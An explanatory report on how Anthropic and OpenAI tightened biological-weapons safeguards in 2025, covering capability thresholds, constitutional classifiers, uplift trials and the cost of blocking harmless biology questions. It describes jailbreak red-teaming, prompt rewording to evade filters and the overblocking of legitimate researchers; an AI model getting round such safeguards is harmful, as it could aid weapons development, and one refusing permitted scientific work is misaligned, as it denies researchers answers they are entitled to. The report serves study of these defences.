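# Tighter biological-weapons refusals in Claude and ChatGPT after the precautionary capability decisions of 2025

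## How AI developers set danger thresholds and why harmless questions get blocked

Claude and ChatGPT are AI chatbots made by the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientists use them to summarise papers, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. Since mid-2025 both chatbots have declined more questions about biology because their makers tightened the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and in August with GPT-5. Neither company had proof that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but both acted under their existing safety policies because they could not rule it out.

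Biology is hard to police because much of it is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge or work can serve both legitimate research and harm. Many vaccine makers, for instance, have to grow the virus or bacterium that their vaccine protects against. A technician at such a firm might ask why a culture is growing poorly, and someone who intends harm could ask the same question. In *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, Jackson (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that its models' skills, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding lab experiments, drive progress but could also help people with little expertise recreate biological threats.

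### Two policies that tie danger to safeguards

Anthropic's policy is the older of the two. The company published the first version in September 2023 and rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. To carry out this commitment, Anthropic sets capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory.

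Anthropic groups its safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the default for every model until May 2025, and ASL-3 is the next level up. Each level includes deployment measures, which limit what users can get out of a model, and security measures, which protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filter.

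The weapons threshold that triggers ASL-3 is CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. An appendix gives a more exact test based on the model's uplift, which is the difference between what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes the attacker has funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge at the start. It concedes in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific cut-off. It also keeps a list of particular abilities that would worry it, and treats that list as sensitive.

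Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment whenever a model is notably more capable than the last one the company fully tested, or when six months' worth of improvements have accumulated. Staff map the most likely routes to harm and test a version of the model without safety training, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They also estimate how much the results might improve before the next assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the evidence shows that the model is still well short of the threshold. If it does not, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply ASL-3. The company anticipated this, writing that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. Applying a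 threshold's safeguards on those grounds is called a precautionary determination.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) treats biology and chemistry as one field and defines two levels of danger in it. A model has High capability if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. The higher level, Critical, includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

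To decide whether a model is High, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with any other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

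OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's act-as-though rule. OpenAI does treat every test result as a lower bound on what users might later extract from a model, and it commits to start on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But a precautionary determination is a judgement call at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic it follows from failing to prove that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI made such a determination in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for *ChatGPT agent*, its July 2025 product.

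The second version also dropped an older scale that ran from Low to Critical. OpenAI had rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN on that scale, and it could deploy only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company came to see re-running the danger tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed method. It now assesses a model's ability without safeguards separately from the strength of the safeguards, so it can sell a model to the public even if the model is rated High.

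Both definitions depend on terms, "significantly" and "meaningful," that no test score can settle. Both companies also use a past year as the baseline, which leaves out the chatbots already on the market, so a model could cross the threshold while adding little to what a rival's product offers. To allow for this, either company may relax its safeguards if another developer goes ahead without comparable ones, though OpenAI adds that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

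Neither policy limits how many harmless requests the safeguards may block. To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic has to show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it, but not that a virologist can still get answers. Both companies write that they want to preserve beneficial use, and OpenAI's panel is supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, but no release depends on meeting these aims.

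### Where a request can stop

A biology request can fail because the model refuses it, a separate filter blocks it, or the company has acted against the account that sent it.

Trained refusal is the oldest of these protections. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests in an ordinary written reply. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes one round of this training. Staff generated prompts of varying harmfulness and several answers to each, and automatic graders scored the answers for refusal, rule-breaking and usefulness. The training favoured the least bad answer if any broke the rules, and otherwise the more helpful and less evasive one. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through its written safety rules before they answer, and from GPT-5 on it has also used safe completions, a method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. Trained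 refusals are sensitive to context, so an honest researcher who explains what the work is for is more likely to get an answer, as is someone who lies about it.

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them even when the chatbot is willing to help. Developers add classifiers because users can sometimes get past a model's training with a jailbreak, a prompt that persuades it to disregard its limits. Anthropic trains its version, the constitutional classifier, on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden uses. In the design Anthropic outlined in October 2024, the classifier updates its score while the chatbot is still writing, so an answer can break off partway through. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards. They are more accurate because they have more time and computing power, according to Anthropic's *Activating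 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but they come too late to stop the answer.

Account enforcement applies to a person or an organisation, so it affects everything they might ask next. OpenAI lists human investigation of flagged conversations, loss of access that can become a permanent ban, and channels to the police. Enforcement of this kind suits the misuse that the companies fear most, because a long pattern of queries is easier to spot than one odd question. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it expects a would-be attacker to need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks if not months. But a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken block by a classifier, because a researcher loses the whole tool instead of one answer.

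### Claude and ChatGPT before May 2025

Until Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released every model under ASL-2, and its main protection against weapons questions was trained refusal. Anthropic also ran automated monitors for breaches of its usage policy. On internal test sets of harmful and borderline prompts, the last model of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor in standard mode and 31% fewer in the mode where it reasons at length before answering. But volunteers with access to the model had shown some uplift on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous ones. Anthropic saw "a substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3, and was already speeding up work on targeted classifiers.

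OpenAI's comparable model was o3, released on 16 April 2025 with the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in every field. In a standard test for needless refusals, o3 complied with 84% of the harmless prompts, compared with 86% for the older o1. The test is deliberately difficult because its prompts touch on safety topics (one asks for the translation of a sentence about building a bomb), so o3 presumably refused harmless requests much less often in ordinary use.

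OpenAI had nevertheless already put a separate biological monitor around o3. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not account for people rewording blocked prompts, a gap it relied on human oversight to cover. At least at OpenAI, then, classifiers came before the High rating, which made strong safeguards a condition of release. Two months later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach a High rating.

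### The arithmetic of rare harm

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks, and each of these blocks is a false positive. A classifier can do well on both and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something if the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is low enough.

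In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages about biology, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of harmful messages (its recall) and 0.5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore blocks 95 harmful messages, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.9% of its blocks are correct, which means it blocks about 53 harmless messages for every harmful one.

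The table varies one figure at a time.

| Invented case | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 0.5% false positives | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| False-positive rate falls tenfold, to 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| It falls tenfold again, to 0.005% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| Recall rises to 100%, false positives stay at 0.5% | 100 | about 5,000 | 2.0% |
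| 1,000 harmful messages instead of 100 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |

A tenfold fall in the false-positive rate spares 4,500 people a refusal without reducing safety, provided that recall stays the same, but five in six blocks are still mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could stop only about one harmless message in 10,500. Even perfect recall would barely raise the share of correct blocks, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by almost ten thousand to one.

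A classifier gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter threshold raises recall, the share of harmful messages blocked, but also blocks more harmless questions. Only a better classifier or a narrower definition of what it should block can improve one rate without worsening the other.

Blocking 53 harmless users to stop one harmful answer is justified if that answer could lead to thousands of deaths. But Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers to make a weapon, so a much looser classifier could be enough if each request had an independent chance of being blocked. If an attacker needed 30 answers and each request had a 50% chance of a block, the chance that all 30 would get through is below one in a billion. However, the chances are not independent for an attacker with a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works every time,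 who gets the thirtieth answer as easily as the first. Anthropic therefore aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures at universal jailbreaks. It said that they were not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, although they might do so incidentally.

The average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. Anthropic called false positives inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Since a classifier errs most often on questions that resemble the forbidden ones, that traffic is likely to come from people who study pathogens. If 20,000 of the million messages in the invented example came from these researchers, and all 5,000 false positives were among them, the classifier would wrongly block a quarter of the researchers' messages and none of anyone else's. The overall rate would still be 0.5%.

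## How Anthropic built a filter for biological-weapons questions, early 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind Anthropic's filter in January 2025, after invited testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past an early version. In May, Anthropic added classifiers of this type to Claude Opus 4, its first release under ASL-3.

To block something new or stop blocking something harmless, staff change the written list behind the classifiers and retrain them, without needing to change Claude itself.

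### From a written list to training examples

The classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written list that sorts subjects into harmful and harmless. Sharma and colleagues published an example list for chemical weapons. Anthropic's biological filter uses the same method with a different list.

The harmful part is short and covers acquiring restricted chemicals, producing them, turning them into weapons and getting around the controls on their sale. The harmless part is several times longer. Much of it is ordinary chemistry, such as common medicines, school experiments and water treatment. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier has a single purpose and Claude's own training has to address other harms. The remaining entries range from gardening advice to making a sandwich. Some harmless entries share words with the harmful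 part (purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture), presumably so that the classifier does not learn to react to "purify" or "scale up" wherever they appear.

The researchers listed some borderline cases as harmless, including "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" and safety rules for laboratories, but they made no separate list for borderline cases. When a request isn't covered, the decision depends on which training examples it most resembles.

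To produce those examples, the researchers give the list to a model they trained to be helpful without refusing. It writes questions on every subject in both halves of the list, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labelled as a dangerous answer would train the classifier incorrectly. The researchers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless questions and answers from contractors, not from users' conversations.

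The harmless examples help keep honest users from being blocked, and adding the ones generated from the harmless half of the list also made the classifiers more than 40% better at stopping jailbreaks. This is probably because of how the researchers set the blocking thresholds. They cap the share of harmless requests that the classifiers may block, then choose the thresholds that stop the most attacks within that cap. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons work, it reaches the cap early, so the researchers have to set its threshold more loosely and more attacks get through.

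The researchers dropped a batch of machine-written attacks from the data for the later version, because the batch's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary between the two.

### Reading the question and the answer

One classifier reads the user's input. It receives the conversation inside a fixed text that explains what to look for, and it completes a sentence saying whether the conversation was harmful. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page for developers, warned that encoded data could trigger the filters, even data unrelated to biology, such as the strings of characters that programmers use to identify versions of their code. This is probably because the classifier's training also covers attempts to make the chatbot communicate in coded messages.

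The second classifier reads only the answer and, unlike the first, can cut it off partway. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it gives a new score estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.

Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The researchers penalise the classifier at every token for the gap between its score and that label. They calculate the score as follows:

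score = (1 − ω) × estimate at this token + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Sharma and colleagues begin with the first term because training on the maximum alone can be unstable. The second term matches actual use, where one high estimate permanently stops the answer. It makes a false alarm early in a harmless text add to the penalty until the text ends, so the classifier learns to avoid isolated spikes.

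A classifier that produced its verdict in words, as the input classifier does, was somewhat more accurate on answers too. The researchers chose the running score anyway because it was easier to use with text that appears as the chatbot writes it. When an answer is stopped midway, a user may already have read something harmful. This happened in 1.17% of cases in a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts.

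The two classifiers together stopped most of what trained refusals missed. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that testers had sent in the earlier trial and counted how many drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. With trained refusals alone, 14% did. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

### What the first versions cost

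The researchers had tuned the version that the testers attacked for safety above all. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made it unusable as a product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten even half as fully as an unguarded model would.

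Testers did get some answers, so Sharma and colleagues estimated how much partial answers would help an attacker. They modeled a project of 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's help. Their best tester's results suggested that an attacker facing the classifiers would get a full answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one for the other 40%. If a half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance of success, the average step succeeds 77% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues call the calculation illustrative. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes, which would make the drop smaller.

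To make the classifiers usable, the researchers expanded the harmless half of the list, generated more varied training data, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new classifiers covered the same range of weapons and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons.

The researchers drew 5,000 conversations at random from free and paying users and found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Chance alone could easily have made the increase a third larger or smaller. Questions about chemical weapons are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all of the 19 were presumably false positives.

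The same version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and priced the classifiers' work at Anthropic's public rates. Input made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers read, so almost all of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time.

The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked far more questions when the chemistry was harder. They blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the rise in refusals in general traffic. Sharma and colleagues thought the classifiers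 were not capable enough to judge difficult chemistry accurately. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks, which supports that explanation, but they cost more to run.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the question. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more computing power, so they put a less demanding classifier in front of it to screen all traffic.

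In the final design, the screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines what gets blocked. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
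|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same with a cheap classifier as a screen | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as a screen, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real messages without blocking any. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system added roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic and reduced refusals by 87%.

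The 87% drop in refusals is measured against the 0.38% rate of January 2025, which came from a different sample and a filter for chemical weapons only. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design to cover the whole range of weapons, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture accounts for a drop of about a third. Stricter limits on false positives probably account for much of the rest. The final design refused more traffic than the two intermediate ones. Anthropic appears to have accepted a few more refusals in return for a system about eight times cheaper than the next best, though the rates come from different periods of traffic, so small differences between them may mean little.

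Scientists may be refused more often than the 0.05% average. Cunningham and colleagues noted, without giving a figure, that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. The second check presumably clears many of these requests, but the published refusal rate doesn't separate scientists from other users.

### What the filter blocked before Claude Opus 4 came out

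The classifiers that Anthropic released in May 2025 fall between these two papers. They were smaller than those that testers had attacked for thousands of hours, and Anthropic aimed for fewer false positives. The company warned that the earlier results might not apply, so it ran new tests and published them in redacted form in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

Three of the tests measured coverage, or how much of the dangerous subject matter the classifiers recognise. Anthropic took existing sets of questions, had a model answer them, and counted an item as blocked if a classifier stopped either the question or the answer.

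| Question set | Items blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | 100% |

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Anthropic presumably used the biology questions, since it was testing its coverage of biology. Li and colleagues wanted to measure dangerous knowledge in AI models, and to test methods for removing it, without publishing that knowledge. Academics and consultants wrote questions on subjects that lead up to the dangerous material, are closely related to it or form one component of it, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Li and colleagues warned that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may lack the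 reasoning to combine what it knows into a weapon.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to daily laboratory work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the test on a newer AI model, its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, and 172 of them require interpreting an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Specialists answered only 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

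The third set came from a trial in which Anthropic studied how much a model helps people plan an attack. It is the only one of the three that targets the use Anthropic fears. Anthropic needed a score of 100% on this set but did not publish the number of items, and a perfect score would prove less if the set were small.

Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the first two sets because the questions that matter most had been deliberately left out of them. A classifier that blocked every item would block a lot of material that is only close to dangerous. Anthropic set a much higher bar for questions it did consider harmful. It disguised 25 such biology questions with known jailbreak techniques, making about 10,000 variants, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

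Anthropic reported the 72.3% result on the VCT as coverage, a sign that the filter detects risky virology. But a virologist could plausibly ask many of these questions in legitimate work, and for that person 72.3% is closer to a false-positive rate. Anthropic says on its help page for Sonnet 4.5 that the filters are not meant to block general scientific discussion or educational content. The VCT questions are more specialised than that, and the page directs researchers who need such answers to apply for an exemption.

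Testers also found a few weaknesses in the classifiers before release, and Anthropic reported that it had effective remedies for all of them. In a separate trial, the company tested how much a successful jailbreak would help a user. It asked 24 people with a scientific background but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did no better than the internet group. With eight people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

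### The price of closing a gap

Anthropic plans to respond to new jailbreaks by quickly retraining its classifiers. To test this, staff split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier trial by date and had a model write variations on the attacks in the first half. They retrained the classifiers on the variations and tested them on the second half, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic said deploying it could take days.

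The retraining also made the classifiers block more harmless biology questions. On GPQA-bio, the biology questions in GPQA, the false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the likely cause was increased blocking of general biology content.

Most users will see a refusal rate far below 21.5%, because GPQA-bio consists entirely of advanced biology, which makes up a tiny part of what people ask a chatbot. The chemical-weapons classifiers of January 2025 also had a much higher refusal rate on GPQA's chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

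For a graduate student in molecular biology, GPQA-bio is a better guide than the average for all traffic. It may even understate the rate for someone who studies pathogens, because most advanced biology has little to do with them. Anthropic expected to bring the rate back down by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology for the training data, but reported no results.

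## Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and applied its new classifiers only to Opus 4. Its tests had shown that every earlier model was well short of the CBRN-3 threshold. They could not show this for Opus 4, though Anthropic had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

### Choosing ASL-3 in advance

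Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test results led Anthropic to warn that its next model might need more protection. After launching 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if nobody had shown by then that the model needed it. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before its policy required them, and that it wanted to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly.

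Anthropic also had a commercial reason to have its safeguards ready, since late safeguards would have delayed the sale of any model that needed them. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported for TIME that Claude was bringing in over $2 billion in annualised revenue. He wrote that Anthropic argues the fear of losing customers gives it an incentive to finish its safeguards on time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to be "proactively prepared".

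Anthropic's announcement presented ASL-3 as a voluntary step, since the policy lets the company use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But by the day of the release, the policy's act-as-though rule already required ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic seems to have chosen the standard voluntarily at first, then become obliged to use it when the test results came in.

### What "could not rule out" meant

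Most of the danger tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models are rule-out tests. Each sets a threshold that a dangerous model should reach, so a model that scores below it is probably safe on that count, while one that reaches it may or may not be dangerous. To find out, Anthropic would need a rule-in test, which requires the model to succeed consistently at tasks that are worrying in themselves. These tests usually involve human volunteers, and Anthropic describes them as much harder to run.

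In May 2025 Anthropic focused on ruling out dangerous capabilities. It was satisfied that Sonnet 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold and that both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were below the next one, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. This does not mean that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was more likely than not to have reached it, and the company published no probability.

The procedure leaned towards caution. Anthropic tested versions of each model from different stages of training and reported the highest score any version achieved on each test, so the results described a composite somewhat stronger than the model customers would get. One internal team wrote up these results and a second criticised them before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision.

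Kaplan explained the reasoning to Perrigo with the example of a novice terrorist, like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, who might use a model to make a far more destructive weapon. He said Anthropic was claiming only that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out", not that it was known to be risky. He also said the company's modelling suggested that a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic is more cautious in the system card, where it writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model, which it does not set out.

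### The planning trial

Anthropic's closest test of what it feared was an uplift trial, for which it hired outside participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude without its safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

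Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk.

The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times) and the Opus 4 group 63% (2.53 times). Every participant also had critical failures, presumably mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

Opus 4's uplift was below the cutoff, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. The arithmetic supports that judgement, since the published margin is 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.86, which is above the cutoff. In a group of ten, a single plan scoring 30 points lower would have reduced the average by that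 much.

No result could have reached the upper line, a fivefold uplift. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also had an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the gap could not exceed 0.75. The trial could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold or leave the question open, but it probably could not have shown that a model had crossed it.

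The uplift score also depends on the grading rubric. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift on Anthropic's bioweapons evaluations at about 2.1 times when the model came out. The Opus 4 system card gives the figure as 1.53, and Anthropic attributes the difference to Deloitte's updated rubric. If both numbers describe the same trial, the new rubric changed the result by about twice the gap between Opus 4's score and the 2.8 threshold.

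Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for developing a biological weapon, which also takes laboratory skill, materials and persistence. It kept a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial.

### Red-teaming and virology tasks

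Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days, with and without safeguards. They had no numerical threshold and were asked to judge whether releasing a model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully raise the risk. For Opus 4, they reported substantially greater risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, although the model did badly in other key parts. Sonnet 4 had improved a little, but not enough in their view to increase harm. Both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

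Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tried before. Nobody outside the company can check this impression, but Anthropic seems to have given it a lot of weight, since it repeats it in both the system card and its report on the new protections.

Opus 4's most awkward results came from two long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. The model had to use software tools over many steps to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% would mean ASL-3 was needed, and anything in between called for more study. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second.

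On a literal reading, Opus 4 crossed a rule-in threshold on one of the two tasks, but Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern. The 83% appears to be the best of five attempts, which would overstate the model's typical performance, though a determined user can also try five times.

| Test | Bar set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
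| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement, not enough to matter |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Match the experts' 22.1% | Above | Above |
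| LAB-Bench (practical biology) | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close to human level |

Anthropic learned little from the last three rows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so passing it no longer distinguished one model from another. On the knowledge questions, both new models did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests of this kind capture the danger at all.

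Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions that lacked safeguards and found some uplift in at least one place but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were clearly below the threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. Another test had no clear threshold, so Anthropic used it only as weak evidence. Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 as preliminary but was confident that Opus 4 was far below that level.

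### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on every test where the two differed. Deloitte's testers thought it performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4, and its uplift of 1.70 was not far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 by weighing all the evidence together, although some of it was inconclusive. Both virology scores were below the rule-in line, as the company noted, but above the rule-out line, a range in which its own rule called for further evaluation. The planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

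Because of the split, a user whose biology question the classifiers blocked on Opus 4 could instead ask Sonnet 4, which had only trained refusals and Anthropic's ordinary monitoring. An attacker could do the same but would get a weaker assistant.

### The threat model and the scope it set

Anthropic has published an outline of its threat model but keeps the details private to avoid encouraging anyone. The attackers are novices, as defined in CBRN-3, who want a biological weapon, especially one that could start a pandemic. The work is prone to failure and often has one or more bottleneck steps, so Anthropic expected a novice to need guidance over weeks or months. Anthropic based the model on consultations with Deloitte and SecureBio and on an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

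Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a good plan from a model and then carry it out alone. It thought this less likely and provisionally left it out of its main analysis, but admitted that it might be wrong and maintained that its safeguards would reduce that risk too. The exclusion is odd because the most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from a planning trial in which participants had two days to produce a plan, which is close to the short interaction Anthropic had set aside. This may matter less in practice, since the classifiers blocked every item from an internal planning trial before the release.

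Because of the threat model, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The announcement refers throughout to all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The restriction appears in a footnote to Anthropic's longer report, which adds that the company was considering extending the coverage. Testing also focused on biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and published no results.

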